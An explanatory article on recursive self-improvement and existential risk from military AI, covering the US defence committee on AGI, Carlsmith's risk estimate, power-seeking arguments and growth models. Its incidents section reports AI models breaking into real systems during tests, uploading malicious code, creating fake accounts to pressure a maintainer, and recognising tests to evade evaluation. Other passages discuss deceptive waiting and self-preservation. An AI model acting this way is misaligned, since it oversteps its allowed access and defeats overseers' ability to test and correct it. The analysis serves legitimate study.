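# Recursive self-improvement and existential risk from advanced military AI

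## What is recursive self-improvement, and why do militaries care about it?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) does part or all of the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research better. Some researchers and officials argue that AI could improve this way from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a short time, and that such a system, built or used in a military contest, could threaten human survival. The idea dates from the early 1960s. By 2026 a US senator had raised it in letters to the Pentagon, and a section of American defence law dealt with the kind of AI it might produce.

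Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that roughly matches skilled people across most intellectual work, though definitions vary. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* quotes IBM's description of AGI as matching or exceeding people "across any task". An earlier draft of the US defence bill required this only for "most cognitive tasks", according to *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026). A system that equalled people at nine tasks in ten would meet the draft bill's definition but not IBM's. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly all intellectual work. Developers differ over the details, but the word typically refers to something still hypothetical, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

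The classic argument for how AI might get from one level to the other comes from Irving John Good, a British mathematician who had worked as a codebreaker at Bletchley Park. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that could far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine would be better at it than people and could design a better machine, which could do the same in turn. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", a term now used for a period in which recursive self-improvement advances AI much faster than human researchers could. He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Scribner, 2026, *What "RSI" means*).

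Good's sketch of an argument gives a reason to think that a machine better than people at everything could take over its own improvement. It does not establish how large each improvement would be or how quickly the next would follow, which depend on growth equations and measurements that Good did not have. His paper was also more than a warning, since he opens the abstract by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but nobody did. The paper also has a small defence connection. In a note reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, Good thanked a typist at IDA, the initials of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon.

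### One program or a whole laboratory

Many people picture "self-improvement" as a single program that changes its own code or its weights (the billions of numbers, fixed in training, that determine how a model responds) and carries on as a more capable system. This cycle could in principle repeat very quickly, but nobody yet knows how to make a large model better at everything by picking out individual weights and changing them.

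AI companies are working towards something more like an organisation. Many copies of a model act as research staff, writing training code, running experiments, preparing data and checking results. Their work produces a new model, which the company trains over weeks or months and which then replaces the old one. No system has to edit itself. According to an OpenAI employee whose account Scribner relays, the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI running experiments under human direction. Anthropic estimates that AI leads about 26% of its research and development.

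A program that could rewrite itself might need little more than the computer it ran on, but a laboratory that uses AI to develop better AI needs chips, electricity, time for experiments, and managers to decide what to train next. Any of these can slow the process, and most give people a place to interrupt it.

The laboratory version also comes in degrees, so people who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has arrived. Scribner defines it as an AI model building better versions of itself without human guidance, which has not happened yet. Under a wider definition, which requires AI to do only part of the research, it has begun.

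### Four outcomes, and the meaning of "existential"

Warnings about military AI often run together outcomes of very different size.

A military accident is a failure of a weapon or command system that harms people its operators did not mean to harm. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a US Patriot air-defence battery classified a returning British Tornado jet as a hostile missile and shot it down, killing both crew members.

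A global catastrophe does damage on the scale of continents. A nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions of people would be one, even if the survivors could eventually rebuild.

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. For example, copies of a model might spread across stolen computers in many countries faster than anyone could find and delete them. In a far smaller, temporary incident in 2026, an OpenAI model accessed Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without human instruction, and several days passed before anyone identified the model as responsible, according to Senator Jim Banks' *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026).

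Engineered diseases would cause human extinction only if they reached every island and polar station and left too few people alive to have descendants.

Evidence for one of these outcomes is often poor evidence for another. The Patriot case shows that an automated weapon can misidentify its target, but it has almost no bearing on the risk of extinction, which requires a cause that reaches every person. AI could also escape control without killing anyone, and a government in full control of its AI could use it to start a war that killed hundreds of millions.

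"Existential" is a wider word than "extinction". The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its present sense in 2002, when he applied it to outcomes that would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. A permanent regime that used AI to watch every citizen and crush every revolt would qualify, even if billions of people lived under it. So would a world in which AI systems kept people alive but never again let them decide anything important. The Black Death killed a third or more of Europe's people, but it was not an existential catastrophe because the population recovered within a few centuries. Defence officials usually use "existential threat" to mean a danger to the survival of a state, but the destruction of one country would not by itself meet Bostrom's definition.

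### The Pentagon's committee on AGI

Defence officials worry that a rival will achieve recursive self-improvement first. If AI began to speed up its own development, a small lead might widen quickly, and the leading state could apply better AI to planning, cyber operations and weapons design. Officials also worry about their own AI systems, which armed forces already use to sort intelligence and help plan operations. In a survey reported in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (DiMolfetta, 2026), dozens of current and former US officials put the chance of humans losing control of AI at 10% or more.

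Both concerns appear in Section 1535 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, the annual US defence policy law, enacted in December 2025. Congress ordered the Secretary of Defense to establish an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. An earlier Senate bill, *S. 2604* (2025), would have named it the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee. The final law uses a vaguer name and does not define artificial general intelligence, although the term recurs throughout the section. The committee has two co-chairs: the deputy secretary of defense, who is the Pentagon's second-in-command, and the country's second-ranking military officer, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The deputy heads of the armed services are also members.

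Under the full text, available in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), the committee must:

- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any now in existence, including systems that approach or achieve AGI;
- analyse the likely course of technologies that could lead to AGI, from current leading models and AI agents to new chip designs and the infrastructure needed to run AI at scale;
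- assess where adversaries of the United States are heading, including any pursuit of AGI;
- analyse how advanced AI in the Pentagon's networks would affect future commanders;
- develop a strategy for adopting such AI, covering resources, measurable goals, safeguards against misuse and the ability of people to override the system;
- study the threat from adversaries' use of advanced AI, and prepare ways to defend against it.

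The safeguards are to maintain appropriate human decision-making only "to the extent practical". The section does not mention recursive self-improvement or extinction by name. Its closest link to recursive self-improvement is the duty to forecast the path to AGI, since any serious forecast has to include an estimate of how much of the coming progress AI itself will produce.

Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, made that connection explicit in a March 2026 letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, obtained by Axios (2026). He wrote that many experts expect AI soon to match or surpass people at various tasks, "including AI research and development itself". He wanted the committee to examine China's security practices and what sabotage of the most advanced models might look like, according to Axios' *Senator pitches Chinese AI questions in Hegseth letter* (2026). In June he urged the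 administration to account for AI that improves itself without human intervention in agencies' tests of new models, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026).

Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public material as of 30 June 2026 showing whether the Pentagon had set up the committee on time or whether it had met. The Pentagon doesn't have to announce either, so this is weak evidence of neglect. A better reason to doubt the committee is that Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own and requires only one meeting a quarter, which could mean three or four meetings before its report is due. The deputy secretary must send the findings to Congress by 31 January 2027 and make the unclassified part public, though a classified annex may hold the rest. The committee's mandate ends on 31 December 2027.

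Its members will also be writing a risk policy for a department whose leadership has already stated a preference for speed. Kraus quotes the AI strategy that Hegseth issued in January 2026: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers or operators intended. Kraus suggests that the Pentagon may carry out the more cautious parts of the defence act with less emphasis on safety than their wording implies.

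### "Super Intelligence" as a government label

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". The new term is easy to mistake for superintelligence, but the order keeps the existing legal definition of AI. Giella quotes that definition as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of human-defined objectives. It covers spam filters and programs that recommend films.

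The change is in vocabulary. The law firm Wiley's client alert, *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, explained that existing statutes, regulations and contracts stay the same unless Congress or the agencies amend them. A new legal definition may follow, because Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*).

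On 13 November the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office. The office's existing programmes and partnerships continue without interruption, according to the announcement in Newsroom America, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). These include the Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence and supports command decisions. Vincent (2026) pointed out in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the new name marks no technological milestone. The name is not evidence that the Pentagon has superintelligence or that the office has set out to build it. By late November the office's website listed only its head and his principal deputy, although earlier versions had named other officials.

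Usage remains mixed. Giella found "SI" and "AI" side by side on the State and Energy departments' websites, and California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep the older term. Spelling is a rough guide to the meaning, since the technology industry usually writes "superintelligence" and the administration writes "Super Intelligence". Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, means systems vastly more capable than people when he warns that humanity could hardly keep control of superintelligence, but a federal notice about "Super Intelligence" may concern any software that meets the old definition of AI.

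The argument that self-improving military AI could end in extinction depends on the answers to several questions. Would AI far more capable than people have both a reason and the means to threaten them? Would self-improvement keep accelerating or slow down, and is AI already speeding up its own development? Would a lead in AI make one state militarily dominant, and would a race for that lead make loss of control more likely? Could AI in weapons or nuclear command cause a catastrophe before anyone builds superintelligence? Could any of these routes kill everyone, and how likely is that?

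## Why might AI smarter than people threaten human survival?

The usual argument has six premises, and it needs all of them:

1. Somebody builds AI that outperforms the best people at work that brings power, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, strategy and persuasion.
2. The AI plans and acts. It pursues objectives, using a picture of the world accurate enough to show what it would gain from power over people.
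3. It is misaligned with what its developers or operators intended.
4. It seeks power over people because power helps with those aims.
5. People fail to stop it.
6. The result is permanent, and bad enough to count as an existential catastrophe.

An AI could threaten human survival without hating anyone. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) contrasts misaligned AI with a nuclear accident. Unlike fallout, which is hard to clean up but spreads passively, a misaligned AI that planned well would try to spread and would adapt to people's attempts to contain it.

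Some writers reach the same worry by analogy. They argue that people control the fate of chimpanzees because people are cleverer, so people should hesitate before building something cleverer still. Carlsmith finds this suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled their fate. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people will shape the AI they build.

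Recursive self-improvement strongly affects whether people could stop a misaligned system, although the argument does not assume it as a premise. If AI capabilities improve quickly, developers have less time to learn from small failures, and a misaligned AI gains more from a small lead.

### Carlsmith's 5%

Carlsmith wrote his report at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. He estimated the probability that each step would come true by 2070, assuming that all the earlier steps had.

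| Claim | Probability, given the claims above it | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI with advanced capabilities, planning and an understanding of power | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Building a version that would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building one that would, but that still looks attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
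| Some deployed systems do seek power this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers almost everyone | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He assigned 80% to incentives because he thought planning and awareness would help with many tasks people want AI to do. The other 20% covers a world in which collections of specialised tools do those tasks instead. On alignment, he expected a perfectly safe system to be very hard to build. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it meets, and he thought training hard against visible power-seeking might achieve much of that.

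Carlsmith thought that once useful but unsafe AI systems existed, they would more likely than not cause damage on the scale of a trillion dollars, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, because careless developers would deploy them and others would follow for fear of falling behind. He was less convinced that the damage would grow into the loss of everything. After disasters, people recall products, pass laws and sign agreements, and countries such as the United States cut back on nuclear power after well-publicised accidents. But a system might behave well for years after deployment and openly defy people only once doing so was worth the risk.

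The last figure, 95%, allows a small chance that the AI would go on to create a good future. Permanence matters practically as well as morally. Grey and Segerie (2025) point out in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that people cannot learn from an existential catastrophe and put better safeguards in place next time, the way they have made most technologies safer.

The product is about 5%, but it is sensitive to small changes in the estimates. Carlsmith assigned 40% both to the claim that safe systems are much harder to build and to the claim that the damage grows into total disempowerment. With his other estimates unchanged, raising both to 80% gives 21%, and lowering both to 10% gives 0.3%. His own high and low inputs gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and he reported that his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood. Progress since 2021 has also made his 65% for the first claim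 in the argument look low, and raising that figure alone to 100% gives 7.9%.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying that his estimate had risen above 10%. He gave no new figures for the separate claims, so readers cannot tell which of them he had come to think more likely.

Multiplying a chain of premises has known weaknesses, several of which Carlsmith lists himself. People hesitate to call anything nearly certain, so each extra premise tends to lower the total. They also struggle to imagine that the earlier steps have already happened. If AI had already done a trillion dollars of damage on its own initiative, most observers would be far more worried about the next step than they are today. A catastrophe could also happen even if one of the premises were false. When Carlsmith regrouped the argument into three steps, he got 65% × 35% × 20%, or 4.6%, but this is a weak check because he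 was already used to thinking in six steps.

*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that Carlsmith's framing lowers his estimate of the risk. Carlsmith asks how people might stumble into catastrophe, when he could ask how they would reach a state in which catastrophe was extremely unlikely. If safety requires many things to go right, the long chain of conditions should be applied to safety instead. Other factors could make the estimate too high. Carlsmith noted that the people he talked to most about the subject were friends and colleagues already worried about it, and that very specific pictures of the future usually turn out wrong.

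Carlsmith's estimate is for permanent disempowerment, not extinction. He mentions mass killing as one route to it, but also describes an AI that gains control largely by peaceful means, such as selling services that people want.

### Why an AI might seek power

The fourth premise rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued for it in 2008, and Nick Bostrom developed it over the following years. Bostrom lists five such means: staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, thinking better, developing technology and acquiring resources. Staying in existence is useful because, for example, a robot cannot fetch coffee after someone has switched it off. Keeping goals unchanged is useful because an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible will make fewer if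 someone gives it a different goal.

Bostrom combined this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A highly intelligent system would then have no built-in tendency to care about people, but it would have a reason to gather resources and remove threats. People could threaten it, and their bodies contain matter it could use. He wrote of existential catastrophe as the "default outcome" of creating superintelligence.

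In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to test that conclusion. He imagined a superintelligent agent called Sia, chose her desires at random, and asked which choices she would be more likely to make. He started from a gap in the argument, which is that power might be useful to Sia without being worth pursuing. A billion pounds would help most people get what they want, yet few try to become billionaires, because trying takes time and usually fails. Similarly, if all Sia wanted was to bring someone a quart of milk as fast as possible, stopping to gather resources would only slow her down.

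Gallow proved that random desires are equally likely to favour either of any two options with different expected consequences. But three biases appear when there are more options or the decision has several stages.

One bias is towards acts that leave less to chance. Suppose that how much Sia likes each possible world is an independent draw from the same bell curve, with standard deviation σ. Her expected satisfaction from an act is the average over the worlds it might lead to, weighted by their probabilities *p*, and the spread of that average is σ√(Σ*p*²). An act with one certain result has spread σ. An act that might lead to any of four worlds with equal probability has spread σ/2, because its good and bad surprises partly cancel. Acts with a wider spread come out best more often (and worst more often), so Sia picks them more often. The effect can be modest. In one of Gallow's illustrations,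 Sia picks each of three options with probabilities of 38%, 33% and 29%.

Sia also leans towards choices that give her more choices later. If she is offered ten prizes, one a day, and can take only one, nine of her ten possible plans begin with waiting. In many decisions, she is also more likely to keep her present desires than to let them change. Southan, Ward and Semler dispute even this last claim in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

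These leanings fall well short of a drive to survive or to rule. Gallow shows that Sia might prefer a round of Russian roulette to a safe option that ends the game, because surviving the round brings another choice. A leaning can also make a choice more likely without making it likely. Someone asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither. Gallow concludes that convergence gives at best weak support for expecting catastrophe by default. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin objects that the convergence argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and he doubts that the existing accounts can support it.

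Developers don't choose an AI's goals at random, although random desires are a convenient way to model ignorance about those goals. Training could produce systems that want power much more or much less than Sia does, and Gallow ends by calling for empirical work on what desires future systems are likely to have.

### How much power, and at what cost

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims: that power would help agents with many different goals, that many intelligent agents would pursue it, and that many would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The argument for existential risk needs the third claim, which he calls "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit". Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule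 of law.

Misalignment also comes in degrees. An AI that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. To threaten humanity, it would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that it would accept disempowering humans to get it. Thorstad accepts that training produces unintended goals. One artificial agent was rewarded for having few visibly unwatered tomatoes, and learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, but then kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. But he points out that many such examples come from very simple systems that could not have understood what their designers wanted.

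Language models understand much more. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, imagined a superintelligence that was told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gave everyone tumours to run trials. When Thorstad put this plan to OpenAI's GPT-4o, it rejected the plan and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence of understanding, but weaker evidence of what a model would do with real tools in the middle of a long task.

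Other researchers have tried to prove that AI would seek power. The best-known theorem, which Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021, concerns an agent that collects rewards as it moves between states. The agent might have a choice between shutting down, which puts it in a single state it can never leave, and entering a room where it can keep moving between states. Under most ways of assigning rewards to states, shutting down is not the best choice, because the agent can reach more states from the room, and a larger set of states is more likely to include a good one.

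In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) replied with a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a huge network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep forever. By the same theorem, most agents should choose Dreamland. If a clever agent wouldn't choose it, then counting states is a poor way to predict what clever agents do. If it would, engineers have an easy way to make an agent harmless. Thorstad adds that the theorem almost entirely ignores the designers, who choose rewards with some care, and that avoiding shutdown is far less than conquering the world.

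In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the original idea. He treats an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities over outcomes, and proves that power is a convergent goal under several versions of this definition. But he also proves that no measure of power ranks every pair of options in a way that predicts what an agent with unknown goals will choose.

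In an example with ten possible outcomes, an AI has two options. It can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely, or raise any one outcome's probability to 25%, leaving the rest at about 8% each. An AI that would be content with anything except one disaster does better by ruling the disaster out, because it is then certain to be content instead of 92% certain. An AI that wants only one particular outcome does better by raising that outcome's probability, which gives it a 25% chance of getting what it wants instead of 11%. Nobody can say which option an AI would take without knowing something about its goals.

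This difficulty shrinks as an agent's power becomes nearly absolute, because an agent that could bring about almost anything would almost always get what it wanted, whatever its goals. Tarsney therefore thinks convergence is most predictive for AI with a good chance of near-total control, and much less so where many agents hold power and even the strongest cannot hope for such control. An AI might still not seek power if it already expected to do well or had a lot to lose by trying. Tarsney leaves open how hard alignment will be, but says a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about.

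Gallow and Thorstad show that catastrophe does not follow from intelligence and an arbitrary goal. They don't show that power-seeking is unlikely, and neither claims to. The case for the fourth premise therefore depends on how capable the AI is compared with everyone else, and on what goals it actually learned in training.

### The military version

In *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, Turchin and Denkenberger add weapons to the list of things that almost any ambitious AI would want. They define militarisation as creating instruments that can kill an opponent or change its will without negotiation, together with the strategy for using them. This definition includes hacking tools as well as missiles.

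Turchin and Denkenberger argue that an AI whose aims have no limit in space or time, or at least cover the whole Earth, will come into conflict with people who have other aims. Its creators might switch it off, governments might move against it, and other teams might build a competitor. It might also have to fight an existing AI or prepare for a future one. The AI would need a way to defeat each of these opponents. This applies even to an AI meant to protect everyone, because it would have to reach everyone and stop any rival that might harm them. Turchin and Denkenberger compare this with Soviet communism, which set out to improve workers' lives and ended up in a nuclear arms race.

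Earlier writers mostly assumed that the first superintelligence would be so far ahead that it could win almost invisibly. Turchin and Denkenberger think several AIs might arrive close together. If a thousand teams were due to succeed at random moments within one year, about eight hours would separate the first from the second. A team that heard of a rival's success might also launch its own system before it was ready. And if each improvement is harder than the last, slower teams catch up. They think a smaller gap in power could mean a more violent conflict.

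They expect this tendency to merge with national defence. A military project that cooperated with people would have an early advantage over civilian projects, and its AI would improve itself faster. That AI would also have distorted values, because a military AI is always aimed at some part of humanity.

The assumption about goals is more plausible in a military setting than elsewhere. Keeping a country safe from attack, unlike delivering milk, is a task that never ends, and it depends on what every other country does. But commanders can give an AI a bounded order, such as guarding one base until Friday, and most orders are closer to this kind. An AI with narrow aims could still help to start a nuclear war, so Turchin and Denkenberger are too quick to suggest that an AI with no ambition to dominate the world would probably have little effect on events.

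An AI with near-equal rivals has good reason to arm, but also reason not to attack, because fighting them would be damaging and might fail. Turchin and Denkenberger themselves cite a model in which intelligent agents trade and cooperate for as long as that benefits them more than force. Force is less likely to benefit an AI whose rivals are nearly as strong, and the nuclear powers have spent decades armed against one another without a nuclear war. Tarsney's result also suggests that rivals discourage attack, since an AI with many rivals could not gain near-total control. However, deterrence might work less well on AI. Carlsmith observes that an AI may have no "return address" for retaliation, could keep backup copies of itself, and would be immune to some weapons that kill people.

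The argument also holds only if AI improves at a moderate speed. If one system pulled far ahead within days, it would have no peers to arm against. If progress took decades, governments would have time to notice an AI building up an arsenal and to respond. The argument also depends heavily on the number of teams. With ten serious contenders instead of a thousand, the same calculation gives an average gap of about a month between first and second, which could be long enough for a fast-improving system to become unbeatable.

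The leading AI models of 2026 come from commercial companies that also sell to armed forces, so armed forces have not had the head start that was expected. Experiments would have to show whether training an AI for combat distorts its values more widely. A defence ministry has good reason to train its AI to obey as well as to win, but an obedient AI would still be dangerous if the people in command gave it dangerous orders.

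### Incidents during tests in 2026

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had instructions saying they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

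Mythos 5 behaved in a more troubling way in a separate test in July by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute had left internet access on and switched off the model's cyber safeguards, and it says that no harm resulted. In its own assessment, published in October, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

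Other developers had similar incidents. Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered a real company's systems during testing, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). Google confirmed that its AI had done the same, according to the Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026). These cases and the OpenAI model's access to Hugging Face bring the total to four leading developers in one year.

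These incidents support the third premise more than the fourth. The models went beyond what their operators intended and acted against real targets, but they were carrying out an assigned task in tests of their ability to attack computers. Nothing in Anthropic's findings suggests that they were gathering power for their own aims, and the developers could still examine the models afterwards. A closer military parallel is a system that is told to attack within certain limits and wrongly reasons that the limits do not apply.

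*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) bears directly on Thorstad's exchange with GPT-4o. The UK institute replayed its scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the attack rate did not fall. When asked about it separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful. A model can therefore give the right moral answer in conversation and act against it during a task, so moral understanding alone is a weak reason to doubt the argument.

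Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that someone was testing them. The attack rate alone doesn't show whether they became better behaved or better at recognising a test.

### What tests can establish

The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, found that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed before release. By July, the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), had described behaviour that undermines human control as both a major practical obstacle to safety testing and an early warning of loss of control.

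The most systematic review of the experiments reaches more reserved conclusions. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, examined 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI escape control. Three of the researchers separately judged whether each study measured the property it was meant to measure, whether it covered all of that property, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. They settled disagreements by majority vote.

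They rated six of the properties "weakly plausible": strategic deception, reward hacking (scoring well by cheating), self-preservation, persuasion, agency, and goals that carry over wrongly to new situations. Deception had the broadest support, with several independent demonstrations, but it remains unclear whether the models deceived on purpose or followed patterns set up by artificial prompts. They rated autonomous replication "speculative", with two studies reaching opposite conclusions. They rated situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, "weakly implausible" because the most rigorous study found evidence against it.

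That last rating seems to conflict with the *International AI Safety Report*, but the two are based on different evidence. The experiments on situational awareness could not easily distinguish self-knowledge from memorised facts, whereas a model may only need to notice artificial details to recognise a test. Uuk and colleagues also covered models available up to mid-2025, at least a year older than those in the 2026 incidents.

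Their overall verdict on loss of control is also "weakly plausible". The phrase describes the quality and direction of the evidence, so it can't be converted into a percentage for use in Carlsmith's multiplication. They chose studies partly for their influence on debate, which favours striking positive results, yet the verdict was still weak. The most common flaw was artificiality, and no study scored high on whether its findings would hold in real use. The 2026 incidents are better evidence of real-world behaviour because the systems under attack were real. But they were accidents, without the controlled comparisons that would show what caused the behaviour.

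Uuk and colleagues leave out what other researchers call passive loss of control, in which competitive pressure or trust leads people to hand more and more decisions to AI until they can no longer oversee those decisions. This can happen without any AI seeking power. It may be the more immediate danger for armed forces that fear being slower than an enemy, and experiments on deception or self-preservation reveal little about it.

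None of this evidence comes from a superintelligence, and it is hard to extrapolate to one. If a weak model lies clumsily in a test, its successors might lie well, or developers might use the result to train them not to lie. A clean result is no easier to extrapolate, because a more capable system would be better at recognising the test. Some experiments are also too dangerous to run realistically. No responsible laboratory would release a model to find out whether it could copy itself across the internet and survive. A system that was waiting to act against people until it could win would also behave much like a safe one in every earlier test.

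## Under what conditions would self-improvement run away?

An improvement to an AI system affects the next improvement in two ways. The better system can do more research, but its builders have used up one of the easier discoveries. Progress speeds up only if research capacity grows faster than the amount of research needed for the next discovery. Good's claim that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion depends on this condition.

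Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give an example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers' worth of ideas make the software efficient enough for the same chips to run two such researchers. Suppose the next doubling of efficiency takes 6 papers and the one after that takes 18. The doublings then last 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If the later doublings instead take 3 papers and 4.5 papers, they last 1.5 months and about 1.1 months, and if the pattern continues, infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates only if each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the one before.

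### The standard model

Most recent work on the question adapts an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning the amount of research work that a given amount of computing power can do. Let L stand for research labour. Then:

yearly gain in A = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

The constant δ (delta) sets how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort and is at most 1. If λ is 0.5, a laboratory needs four times as many researchers to make discoveries twice as fast. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays fixed, the percentage growth rate halves when efficiency quadruples. With human researchers, progress therefore slows unless the workforce keeps growing.

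AI changes this by supplying the labour. Suppose that AI does all the research, using a fixed amount of computing power, C. The amount of labour is then C × A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips do twice the work. Putting C × A in place of L, as the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord does in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), gives:

yearly gain in A = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

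If λ is larger than β, the exponent on A is above 1 and growth is faster than exponential, so the percentage growth rate keeps rising. If λ equals β, growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, efficiency still rises, but by a shrinking percentage each year. Researchers usually express the condition for accelerating progress as a ratio λ/β above one. This ratio, the returns to AI research, is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

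The table shows how A would grow from a starting value of 1 if δ × C^λ equalled 1 per year.

| Years | Exponent 0.9 | Exponent 1 | Exponent 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 7.4 | 9.3 |
| 5 | 58 | 148 | 1,024 |
| 9 | 613 | 8,103 | 10 billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | 22,026 | infinite |

With an exponent of 1.1, A equals 1/(1 − 0.1t)^10 after t years, so it grows 1,024-fold in 5 years and becomes infinite at year 10, a mathematical singularity. With an exponent of 0.9, A equals (1 + 0.1t)^10, so it takes 10 years to grow 1,024-fold and never becomes infinite.

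Large gains therefore do not require a singularity. A thousandfold gain in ten years would transform what a laboratory or an army could do, even though the growth rate fell the whole time. Early measurements would also be a poor guide to which curve progress was following, since the gains after one year differ by only about a tenth.

Self-improvement can be fast at first even if it doesn't run away. Eth and Davidson consider a case where returns are 0.7, well below the threshold, and the first doubling of efficiency takes one month. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but efficiency still rises about 30-fold in under a year.

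The A in these equations measures efficiency, not intelligence. More efficient software lets a laboratory run more copies of its AI researchers, and Ord calls the result a "labour explosion". He regards the model as a lower bound, because the AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. But the model could also be too generous. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that it lets quantity replace quality without limit. The model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

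### Generation time

A laboratory improves its AI in rounds, with each system helping to build the next, whereas in the standard model progress is continuous. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time and shows that it determines whether a singularity is possible.

If every round of self-improvement takes the same time, capability cannot become infinite by any particular date, however large each improvement is, because only a finite number of rounds fit before that date and each adds a finite amount. Ord proves that a singularity requires both that the rounds shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them take a finite total time, and that their gains add up without limit.

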